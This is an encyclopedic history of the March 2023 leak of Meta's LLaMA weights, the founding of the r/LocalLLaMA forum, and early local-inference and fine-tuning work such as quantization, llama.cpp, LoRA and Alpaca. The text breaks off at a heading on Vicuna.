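# The founding of r/LocalLLaMA after the March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

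## LLaMA and the leak of its weights, February to March 2023

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the discussion site Reddit for people who run large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on their own computers. It opened around 10 March 2023. The name comes from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had announced two weeks earlier and offered only to researchers it approved. In the first days of March an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link through which anyone could download the models, and people with no connection to Meta were soon trying to run them at home.

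### Weights, memory and copies

A language model handles text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and the process that produces the model is called training. Both consist largely of arithmetic with a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets their values, and together they make up the model's weights. A "7B" model has about seven billion parameters.

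Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher with the username shawwn, listed LLaMA's weight files in *llama-dl*, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The smallest model takes up 13.5 gigabytes and the largest about 131, or two bytes per parameter. To run a model at a good speed, the weights have to fit into VRAM, the memory on a graphics card. The data-centre cards on which Meta trained LLaMA held 80 gigabytes each, while gaming cards of the time mostly held between 8 and 24, so file size largely determined which models a person could run.

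A company that offers a model through a website keeps control of it, because every request passes through the company's computers. It can retrain the model, block a user or shut the service down. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the company or an internet connection, and each copy is as good as the original. BitTorrent, the file-sharing system that the leaker used, makes deletion even harder. According to Rutgers University's *Peer-to-peer content delivery*, a downloader collects the file in pieces from other users, checks each piece against a digital fingerprint, and can pass a piece on as soon as it arrives. Everyone who downloads the file can become another source for it, so removing any single machine would not end the sharing.

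### What Meta released

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, with a paper by fourteen of its researchers. Earlier work on how best to spend a training budget had recommended training a 10B model on about 200 billion tokens of text. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this advice ignored the cost of inference, which keeps adding up after training when a model is widely used. The Meta team found that a 7B model kept improving even after a trillion tokens, so it trained small models for much longer than the earlier work recommended. The resulting models were capable for their size, and the 13B version could run on a single data-centre card.

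| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size of files | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 13.5 GB | 35.1% |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 26.0 GB | 46.9% |
| 33B ("30B" in the file names) | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.1 GB | 57.8% |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 130.6 GB | 63.4% |

All the training text came from publicly available sources. English web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 67%. C4, a filtered dataset from the same archive, made up another 15%. Code from GitHub, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, and the rest came from scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Presser, who would soon spread the leaked weights, had compiled Books3, one of the two book collections.

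The paper mainly compared LLaMA with GPT-3, the 175B model on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues wrote that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. Their figures support this, though some margins are thin. On the seven common-sense tests that reported scores for both models, LLaMA-13B led on five and trailed on two by about a point each. Its largest lead was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 78.1 against 60.5. On HellaSwag, which tests the completion of short passages, it led by only 79.2 to 78.9. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9, three points below LLaMA-13B and well above LLaMA-7B.

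All four were base models rather than chatbots. They only continued a text, so a user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to type the beginning of one and let the model finish it. The researchers also tested for toxic and biased output. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, the 65B model's output scored 0.141 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.081 for the 7B model. They added that such tests were not enough to fully understand the risks.

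Meta released the weights only to people who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use. In its announcement, which Cox quoted in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said the licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Successful applicants received a download link.

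### The torrent

The arrangement lasted about a week. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* has the most detail on the post. At about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent, the pointer that a BitTorrent program needs to find a download, on 4chan's technology board. The post appeared in "AI Chatbot General", a long-running thread whose members tried out new chatbots for role-play. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday 3 March. Time zones do not explain the difference, since 9:45 pm in India is Thursday morning in New York. The torrent may have gone up on Thursday and spread on Friday, but none of the three outlets reports that.

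Sources also disagree about what the torrent held. Analytics India Magazine lists only the 7B and 65B models. Presser downloaded all four sizes from another source and then pointed a BitTorrent program at the folder. The program began sharing the files at once, so he concluded that they were all identical to the torrent's. His check is the better evidence, at least for the torrent in circulation on 4 March. CyberScoop mentions a variety of torrents, so an earlier one may have held less. The magazine is also careless with figures elsewhere. It says that even the smallest LLaMA beats GPT-3, which Meta's own scores contradict. There is no doubt that the files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta had distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

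The leak soon reached Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, where users submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or decline. One offered the torrent link, together with Meta's application form, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application process. A second request linked to an alternative set of weights.

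Most of what is known about the spread beyond 4chan comes from Presser, who published, as shawwn (2023), the transcript of his interview with The Verge. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he grew impatient and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had left it in by accident. The link still worked, and it delivered the weights straight from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes a second. Presser put a script that used the link on GitHub and announced it on Twitter. The full set of four models, 235 gigabytes, downloaded in 19 minutes.

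Meta closed the link within two hours. Presser began to copy the files to R2, a Cloudflare storage service. R2 does not charge for downloads, while most such services charge for every gigabyte downloaded, which makes it expensive to distribute large models for free. According to his log on the *llama-dl* page, Meta had closed the link by 2:43 am US Central time, and the replacement was running by 3:58. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models as a result, but he had no count.

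Many who tried LLaMA that weekend thought it was poor, and Presser noted that the 30B model did not seem to know who Captain Picard was. He later put most of the blame on Meta's sample code, particularly its settings for choosing each token. These allowed too much randomness and did not penalize repetition, so the model repeated itself. With better settings, he judged it "very close" to the strongest version of GPT-3. This was one enthusiast's impression after a few hours of testing with Star Trek prompts, but it agrees with the benchmark scores.

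### Meta's response, and the official queue

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Cox that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy would "balance responsibility and openness". Meta kept supplying the models to approved researchers, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Analytics India Magazine noted that Meta took no visible action against the leaker in the first few days, although the stray link pointed to one applicant. Presser thought the company could identify that person by checking the list of links it had sent out.

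Meta tried to have the copies taken down. By 7 March it had asked GitHub to remove one user's LLaMA repository, and Clement Delangue, the head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was cautioning people against uploading the weights. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a copyright complaint against Presser's repository dated 20 March, had a wider effect. Because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories. Presser's repository contained a script and a page of explanation, but not the weights. Such a notice works against a company that hosts the material, but the torrent had no host, and Presser had written in a later version of *llama-dl* that it "isn't going anywhere."

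Meta was slow to answer some official applications. Around 20 March, a member of r/LocalLLaMA who had applied two weeks earlier, almost certainly from a university email address, asked the forum how long approval took. This person kept checking for a reply while others were already experimenting with Alpaca, a model that a Stanford team had built on LLaMA. The slower second version of Presser's script downloaded the LLaMA files in 98 minutes. The Decoder, a technology news site, found numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave other applicants access without much questioning. Both accounts could be true if Meta was reviewing many applications by hand, but these anecdotes don't show how many people it approved.

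### The dispute over the leak

The Verge quoted a tweet by Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, who wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." He called the open release of such models a terrible idea. As a counterpoint, The Verge cited a blog post by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who observed that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time but that "there don't seem to be any documented cases". They did not count websites overrun by AI-written spam, because they judged that the people responsible did not intend harm, although Ladish's prediction had included spam.

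Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that each widely distributed model with unknown capabilities was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous capability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

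The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, noticed the same asymmetry but came out in favour of openness. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence. The Stanford team, for example, was withholding Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. The newsletter accepted that the risk of automated scams and propaganda was real, but judged that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had done significantly more good than harm so far. Those models are limited evidence about LLaMA, which was considerably stronger. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6 on MMLU, little better than the 25 expected from guessing, while LLaMA-65B scored 63.4.

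Some of the criticism concerned the method of release rather than openness itself. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would make companies more reluctant to share models with academics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* compared the problem to the one studios face when they send critics copies of unreleased films, and suggested hidden marks that would identify each recipient's copy. Such marks might deter leaks, but they would not help recover a file that had already leaked.

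On 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that covers privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company "should have known" the models would spread. They granted that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws and keep a few large firms from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment, and that a model remains permanently available to criminals once it is public. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, on what criteria, and with what safeguards.

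As evidence, the senators reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a son begs for money, while LLaMA complied. The comparison fairly describes what each would produce, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, whereas LLaMA was a base model that nobody had trained to refuse anything. Zuckerberg declined to comment for VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open*, though Meta reaffirmed its commitment to an "open science-based approach". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told VentureBeat that the letter was a threat to open source and part of a "politics of intimidation".

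The misuse these writers could cite by then was minor compared with the predictions. The senators cited people who had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca's public demonstration, which Stanford had taken down after it gave false and troubling answers. The Batch mentioned BasedGPT, a LLaMA chatbot that users had prompted to produce hate speech; its maker said he had obtained the weights legitimately. On 7 June, the day after the senators' letter, *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) described an AI of that name as a new weapon for online radicalisation on 4chan. None of these was the wave of phishing Ladish had expected, and the senators wrote that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen".

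## The first posts and how LLaMA ran on home computers, March 2023

### The post archive and the opening date

Much of what the forum's early members asked and measured survives in LocalLLaMA-posts, a public dataset on Hugging Face. It includes each post's title, text, author and score (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), but not the comments. Posts that moderators removed or authors deleted usually keep only their titles. Many of those were requests for technical help, so readers can often tell that someone had a problem but not what it was.

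The first entry is titled "r/LocalLLaMA Lounge". New Reddit forums commonly began with a lounge post for general chat, so the founder probably wrote it, but the archive lists the author only as "deleted".

The archive gives creation times only from April 2023, but Reddit numbers its posts in one sequence, using the digits 0 to 9 and then the letters a to z, so earlier dates can be estimated. The Lounge is post 11o1kkq. A later page of the archive on Hugging Face dates post 1298rat, about 35.6 million posts further on, to the early hours of 2 April. Reddit was adding roughly 1.65 million posts a day at the time, which puts the Lounge about three weeks earlier. A post closer to it in the sequence, edited by its author late on 13 March, implies that the Lounge went up by the morning of 11 March at the latest. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of the forum, used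 posts from 10 March onwards, so that is the most likely opening date. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024) also dates the forum to March 2023, and quotes its stated purpose as to "discuss about Llama, the large language model created by Meta AI".

By the same count, an installation guide appeared about two and a half hours after the Lounge. Its author deleted it, and the user Technical_Leather949 posted one with the same title an hour later. That user then shared LLaMA 13B's answers to some challenge questions, and another member started a collection of useful prompts. The next post was a screenshot from someone whose installation on Windows 11 did not work.

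### The install guide

"How to install LLaMA: 8-bit and 4-bit" became the forum's main reference. Moderators pinned it to the top of the page, and its score of 264 is more than four times that of any other post from the forum's first two weeks. The Hugging Face archive preserves only the 6 April version, which followed nearly four weeks of revision. Some of the text must have been added after the original post, because the guide explains Alpaca, which Stanford announced on 13 March, and recommends several models built after that. At least one figure also changed. In mid-March a member quoted the guide's VRAM requirement for running the 13B model at 4 bits as 12 GB, but the April version lists 10 GB.

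The guide opens with a short Q&A, which warns that LLaMA is not like ChatGPT and needs a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. It then gives the hardware requirements, installation steps for Linux and Windows, and recommended settings. For precise answers, it suggests penalizing repetition and choosing only from the most probable tokens, which addresses the two faults Presser had found in Meta's sample code.

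It also links directly to all four sizes of the weights, which an account called decapoda-research had uploaded to Hugging Face in a format that common AI software could read. The links were still in the guide a month after the company's chief executive had cautioned people against such uploads. Two more links led to torrents of 4-bit versions. Members who followed the guide therefore didn't need Meta's approval or the original 4chan torrent.

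### Fitting the weights into memory

The "8-bit" and "4-bit" in the guide's title refer to quantization, storing each weight in fewer bits. Meta distributed LLaMA with 16 bits per weight. A byte is eight bits, so the size of the weights in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The 7B model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, takes up 13.4 GB at 16 bits, 6.7 GB at 8 bits and about 3.4 GB at 4 bits. The 65B model shrinks from 130.4 GB at 16 bits to 65.2 GB at 8 bits and 32.6 GB at 4 bits.

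The table compares this arithmetic with the smallest graphics card that the April version of the guide recommended. All figures are in gigabytes.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 8 bits | Card for 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Card for 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13.4 | 6.7 | 10 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 13B | 26.0 | 13.0 | 20 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 30B | 65.0 | 32.5 | 40 | 16.3 | 20 |
| 65B | 130.4 | 65.2 | 80 | 32.6 | 40 |

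At 4 bits, the 30B model could run on a 24 GB gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 3090. The 65B model could run on two of them, and one member reported doing so. Another member, who had a 12 GB card, expected the 13B model to fit but ran out of memory, probably because they had loaded the unquantized version, which needs 26 GB.

The recommended cards have more memory than the weights alone would take up, for two main reasons. First, a quantized file stores both the small numbers and the scale factors needed to turn them back into approximate weights. In the first 4-bit files for llama.cpp, a program described below, the 7B model took up 4.2 GB, or five bits per weight rather than four.

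The text itself also takes up memory. For every token in the prompt and the answer so far, the model stores intermediate results that it uses to compute the next token. An early llama.cpp log shows 512 MB set aside for 512 tokens with the 7B model, or one megabyte per token. LLaMA could handle up to 2,048 tokens, and larger models need more memory per token. In early April, a member reported that the 65B model ran out of memory on a 40 GB card, the size the guide recommended, when the text grew too long.

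Using fewer bits also makes the weights less accurate. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.7 and 0.7 and the software rounds each one to the nearest 0.1. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.034. One such error hardly matters, but a model contains billions of them, and each layer passes its errors on to the next.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022), published a few months before LLaMA came out, describes a method for limiting the damage from rounding. The method aims to preserve the output of each layer rather than the individual weights. Let W be the weights of a layer and X the inputs that reach it when the model processes a small sample of text. GPTQ searches for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference between the old and new outputs. It rounds the weights one column at a time, and after each step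 it adjusts the remaining columns to cancel part of the error. For example, if two inputs nearly always have the same value and rounding lowers the first one's weight by 0.03, raising the other's by 0.03 leaves the output almost unchanged. A matrix calculated from X determines how large each adjustment should be.

The procedure needs no retraining. Frantar and colleagues quantized models with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one graphics processor, and reported a negligible loss of accuracy at 3 or 4 bits. Smaller models generally lose more accuracy from rounding, so a 7B model might not do as well. A programmer called qwopqwop200 adapted the method for LLaMA in GPTQ-for-LLaMa, and the guide included instructions for installing this code for 4-bit use. Around 24 March a member reported that the researchers had contacted the project to help improve it. *G²PTQ* (2026) still uses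 GPTQ as a point of comparison for a newer method.

Within days of the subreddit's opening, some members wanted to go below 4 bits. One asked for a 3-bit version of the 13B model, "as I keep failing to make it myself". Another linked to an article titled *Int-4 LLaMa is not enough*, with the promise that 3 bits would save a further 35% of memory and run the 65B model in 24 GB. That was optimistic, because going from 4 bits to 3 shrinks the weights by only a quarter, and the rest of the saving had to come from elsewhere. At 3 bits, the 65B weights alone take up 24.5 GB. In April, the guide covered only 8 and 4 bits.

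### llama.cpp

Quantization made the models smaller, but Meta's code still required an Nvidia card. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, removed that requirement by rewriting LLaMA to run on ordinary computers, as he had already done with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The file times in Gerganov's *llama.cpp* (2023) show that he posted the first files on the evening of 10 March, within about a day of the forum's creation.

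Meta's version relied on PyTorch, a large software library for AI, and on CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its graphics cards. Gerganov wrote his version in plain C and C++, and it needed no outside libraries to run a converted model. It kept the 4-bit weights in the computer's main memory and did the calculations on the central processor. Main memory is cheaper than VRAM, and most home computers had more of it.

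A central processor is much slower at arithmetic than a graphics card, but that matters less than one might expect. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) explains that the computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor for every token, which often takes longer than the calculation. In Gerganov's sample run, a Mac with one of Apple's own processors produced a token every 61 milliseconds. Reading a 4.2 GB model once in that time means moving almost 70 GB a second. Storing the weights in 4 bits rather than 16 therefore let the model fit into ordinary memory and reduced the amount of data to move for each token.

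Gerganov introduced the program on a page titled *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, where he wrote that he had "hacked" it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. At first it ran only the 7B model, and the 4-bit version worked only on Apple's processors. He did not know how much quantization harmed the output, and an early bug produced garbage. A few days later, the llama.cpp page listed support for Windows, Linux and Android, for the larger models, and for a chat mode in which the user could interrupt. It still gave no figure for the loss of quality, and it included a request not to judge LLaMA by the results.

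Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, used the program to run the 7B model on his laptop on the night of the program's release, and ran the 13B model the next morning. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) compared this to the August 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on their own machines, which set off a rush of experiments. GPT-3 would have needed several data-centre cards costing more than $8,000 each, and he had expected to wait a few more years to run a model of that class on his own hardware.

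"GPT-3 class" was generous for the first model he ran, LLaMA-7B, which scored well below GPT-3 on MMLU. The phrase described the 13B model better, although Meta's scores were for the 16-bit version and nobody had yet tested Gerganov's 4-bit version. Willison noted the same day that the laptop was a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, but the 4-bit 13B file was just under 8 GB and would have fitted on a much cheaper machine.

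Willison listed spam, romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalization as likely harmful uses. He observed that companies such as OpenAI had provided "a thin layer of defence" that no longer existed once people ran models themselves. He also expected LLaMA to matter mainly as a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its licence. Years later, he wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's impact on local models. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio came to rely on llama.cpp, and its founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

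### How fast it ran

Early members posted timings from whatever hardware they had. On 14 March, one member reported that llama.cpp on an Intel Core i7-10700K, a desktop processor from 2020, averaged 160 milliseconds per token for the 7B model, 350 for 13B and 760 for 30B. These are about 6.3, 2.9 and 1.3 tokens per second.

| Hardware | Model, at 4 bits | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mac with an Apple processor (Gerganov) | 7B | 16.3 |
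| Intel Core i7-10700K | 7B | 6.3 |
| Intel Core i7-10700K | 13B | 2.9 |
| Intel Core i7-10700K | 30B | 1.3 |
| Nvidia RTX 2080, 8 GB | 13B | 3.6 to 11.9, when it worked |
| Nvidia Tesla M40 | 30B | about 8, falling to 1 or 2 when hot |
| Raspberry Pi 4, 4 GB | 7B | 0.1 |

On the Intel processor, an answer of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would take 32 seconds with the 7B model, 70 seconds with 13B and just over two and a half minutes with 30B. The 7B model produced text about as fast as people read, and 30B was usable for someone willing to wait. The same member said that 30B needed only 20 GB of main memory and no graphics card.

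A member called qrayons posted the RTX 2080 result to show that the guide's requirements were too strict. The 13B model did run on the 8 GB card, but 11 of the 24 attempts logged in the post produced no tokens, in most cases after 18 to 36 seconds of waiting. Qrayons noticed that this usually happened when the input was long, but was not sure that memory was the cause. It probably was, because the weights alone take up 6.5 GB, which leaves at most 1.5 GB for the scale factors, the text and everything else on the card. The guide's requirements were therefore too strict for short questions but about right for a conversation.

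One member found that the 30B model ran much faster with llama.cpp on a laptop with Apple's M1 Pro than on an RTX 3090 in a Windows computer. The 3090 can read its memory several times faster than the M1 Pro, so the early 4-bit software for graphics cards was probably the cause. The owner of the Tesla M40 had trouble with overheating. The card, an old data-centre model made for a server with its own fans, reached 87°C after a few prompts and became very slow.

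Running LLaMA on the smallest machines was mostly a demonstration. Willison reported that one programmer ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny low-cost computer, on 12 March, at ten seconds per token. Another ran LLaMA on a Pixel 6 phone the next day, at 26 seconds per token. In Gerganov's test, the 7B model needed about 4.5 GB of memory, more than the Pi had, so the Pi probably had to keep reading part of the model from much slower storage.

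None of these figures came from a controlled test. Members used different software, prompts and settings, and seldom said how long their inputs were. The figures are good evidence of what was possible on a given machine, but weaker evidence of how two machines compare.

### Making it work

Most members with a graphics card used text-generation-webui, which ran a model on the user's computer and provided an interface to it in a web browser. The program, by a developer known as oobabooga, had a chat window, fictional characters to talk to, and sliders for the settings. The guide recommended it to anyone with suitable hardware and mentioned llama.cpp only under "other ways to run LLaMA".

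Installation could be difficult. On Windows, the April version of the guide listed 22 steps for setting up a 4-bit model. The user had to install the 2019 edition of Microsoft's programming tools specifically, build part of the software from source code, and switch GPTQ-for-LLaMa to a specific earlier version. The 8-bit method required replacing a file and editing someone else's code by hand. The components were changing from day to day, and an update to one could break the others. On 18 March a member warned that new installations of text-generation-webui had stopped working.

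Titles in the Hugging Face archive such as "Cuda Frustration", "always get CUDA not found error" and "it's generating random text" suggest that users were frustrated. One person installed the 7B model on a 12 GB card and got an empty window with no output. Another tried "a bazillion and 1 different methods" before discovering that the 8-bit software did not support older Nvidia cards, then posted a 14-step fix for others who had one. A third wrote a script to automate the Windows installation and called it a "bandaid". People rarely post about installations that go smoothly, so the share of attempts that failed can't be estimated from these complaints.

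llama.cpp was easier to install but had no graphical interface, only a command line. On 14 March, the member with the Intel timings asked whether someone could combine it with text-generation-webui. Around 23 March a user called HadesThrowaway announced llamacpp-for-kobold, which joined it to a different interface. KoboldAI was an existing program for writing fiction with a language model, with tools for editing a story and for keeping notes on its characters and world. The new package made llama.cpp look like a KoboldAI server, so that the interface could use it without changes. It was smaller than 1 MB without the weights and needed nothing else except Python, a common programming language. In another version, a Windows user only had to drag the model file onto the program's icon. The announcement scored 62, the highest of any post in those two weeks apart from the guide.

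By then members were also connecting LLaMA to other models. One ran the 13B model, Whisper and Stable Diffusion on a single RTX 4090, and another built a text adventure using LLaMA for the narration and Stable Diffusion for the illustrations.

Users who got LLaMA running still had only a base model. A member called ed2mXeno spent about eight hours getting "nothing but garbage" out of LLaMA 13B, then described the problem to ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote a long introduction for LLaMA to continue, which presented the text as the work of a polite scientific chatbot. With this prompt, LLaMA produced a working JavaScript function and a fluent, slightly inaccurate account of the Moon. The output also contained made-up questions from the user, arguments against LLaMA's own answers and rambling about Stack Overflow. ed2mXeno found this hilarious and shared the prompt with the forum on 17 March.

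## Alpaca, Vicuna and other models built on LLaMA, March to May 2023

### From continuing text to following instructions

ed2mXeno got eight hours of "garbage" from a base model because, in the documents it had learned to continue, an answer does not always follow a question. On 24 March another member, Pan000, recalled the same surprise from early access to GPT-3. After "What's the capital of France?", the most obvious continuation was another geography question, as in a quiz. ed2mXeno's chatbot prompt made an answer the likely next thing in the text, but it had to come before every conversation, where it used up part of LLaMA's 2,048 tokens.

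Fine-tuning on instructions builds the expectation of an answer into the weights. A developer collects pairs of an instruction x and a good response y, then trains the model further to predict the response. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to token t of the response, given the instruction and the tokens before it. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the sum, and one at 0.8 adds only 0.22. The model still predicts one token at a time, but after thousands of such pairs, an answer is the most likely continuation of a request.

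### Stanford Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed that LLaMA could be trained to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta had supplied the base model, so the Stanford team mainly needed examples, which are expensive to commission from people. The team took 175 instructions and responses that people had written for an earlier project and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which already followed instructions, generate more like them. This produced 52,000 different instructions with responses for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on them took three hours on eight A100 data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each and cost less than $100.

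Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which, on requests such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With 179 comparisons, the result is compatible with a true win rate between about 43% and 58%. The test also covered single requests rather than conversations, and did not check facts systematically. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited, and reported that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city has not been since 1974.

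The team published the data and the training recipe but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. The public demonstration had a content filter and a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that helps others recognize it as Alpaca's. The researchers conceded that people could get around both by training their own version. They argued that publishing the data added little risk because the recipe was so simple that describing it already revealed most of it.

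Willison had been wondering how hard it would be to fine-tune LLaMA, and was stunned that such quality came from the smallest of the four models. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Alpaca: a strong open source instruction following model* quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought few people realized "what a big deal" Alpaca was, because any company that sold wide access to its model was also letting competitors copy it cheaply. The main dispute about these models became whether competitors could really copy a model this way.

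### LoRA and the 24 GB card

Few members of r/LocalLLaMA had eight A100s. Ordinary fine-tuning needs far more memory than inference because the software also stores, for each weight, the direction to change it and running averages of past changes. With common settings, this comes to about 16 bytes per weight, or 107 GB for LLaMA-7B.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021), on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change to each weight matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

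W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses a small rank r, and α sets the strength of the change. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

In LLaMA-7B, a typical attention matrix, used to relate tokens to one another, is 4,096 by 4,096 and has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, B and A have 32,768 weights each, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the number in the full matrix. Alpaca-LoRA, a project by the programmer Eric Wang, initially adapted two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which required training about 4.2 million parameters, 0.06% of the model. The fixed weights could stay in 8-bit form, taking up 6.7 GB and leaving room on a 24 GB card for the other data needed for training.

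A link to Alpaca-LoRA appeared on the forum around 15 March, two days after Stanford's announcement, under the title "finetuning possible on 24GB VRAM now". By 19 March members could download a 13B version, and the April install guide also listed one for 30B. LoRA files were also small enough to share easily. One member who had trained LLaMA-7B on their own data got a 30 MB file and asked the forum how to combine it with the 13.5 GB model.

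Around 20 March, Pan000 asked whether anyone would make fine-tuning work with 4-bit weights, hoping to adapt the 30B model on an RTX 3090. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues published a method for doing this in *QLoRA* (2023) on 23 May. They kept the base model in 4 bits, trained LoRA matrices on top, and fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on a single 48 GB card. They estimated that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of that model would take more than 780 GB of GPU memory.

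### New models and better data

LoRA files contained none of Meta's weights, but a fully fine-tuned model was a modified copy of LLaMA, so some developers published only the differences. If a LLaMA weight was 0.234 and the fine-tuned one was 0.251, the file held 0.017, which the user added to the weight in their own copy of LLaMA. The Hugging Face archive includes a link, dated about 18 March, to a recreation of Alpaca published this way. Stanford later released its own weights as differences too, according to dasarpai's *Stanford Alpaca*, a blog post summarizing the project's GitHub page. This format nominally respected Meta's licence, but users could apply the differences to a leaked copy of LLaMA as easily as to an approved one.

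Members soon found fault with Alpaca's data. Pan000 cited a request to build a model that predicts share prices. The recorded response describes what the model would do and promises that a notebook "will have code", but contains none. "They're training it to pretend to help," Pan000 wrote. The wider complaint was that people do not treat everything they hear as a question or an order, so a model trained only on questions and orders would respond unnaturally. Pan000 planned to write thousands of better examples and asked for volunteers to help with the training.

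Sixhaunt described a more automated approach on 2 April. Starting from data that others had already cleaned, Sixhaunt used gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to write new responses and check whether each instruction made sense. Sixhaunt reviewed the rejected instructions by hand and searched for phrases such as "as an ai language model", which still appeared in fewer than 0.5% of the new responses. This approach probably improved the answers but also tied the data more closely to OpenAI's models. People who wrote their own material found it slow. One member, who wanted 20 MB of role-play scenes and expected the work to take half a year, complained in a post preserved by Hugging Face that OpenAI's model often stopped following the format or started "preaching".

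Other developers collected more output from OpenAI's models. The company Nomic AI released GPT4All on 28 March, having used LoRA to train LLaMA-7B on about 437,000 prompts and responses. The responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, not GPT-4 as the name suggests. Nomic spent about $500 on the data and about $100 on the final training run. The developer chavinlo made gpt4-x-alpaca by further training a 13B version of Alpaca on responses from GPT-4. By 6 April the forum's install guide listed it as the "current top choice". Baize was trained on 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT produced by talking to itself. Another group trained MedAlpaca on medical flashcards, wikis and dialogues.

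### Vicuna and its 90%

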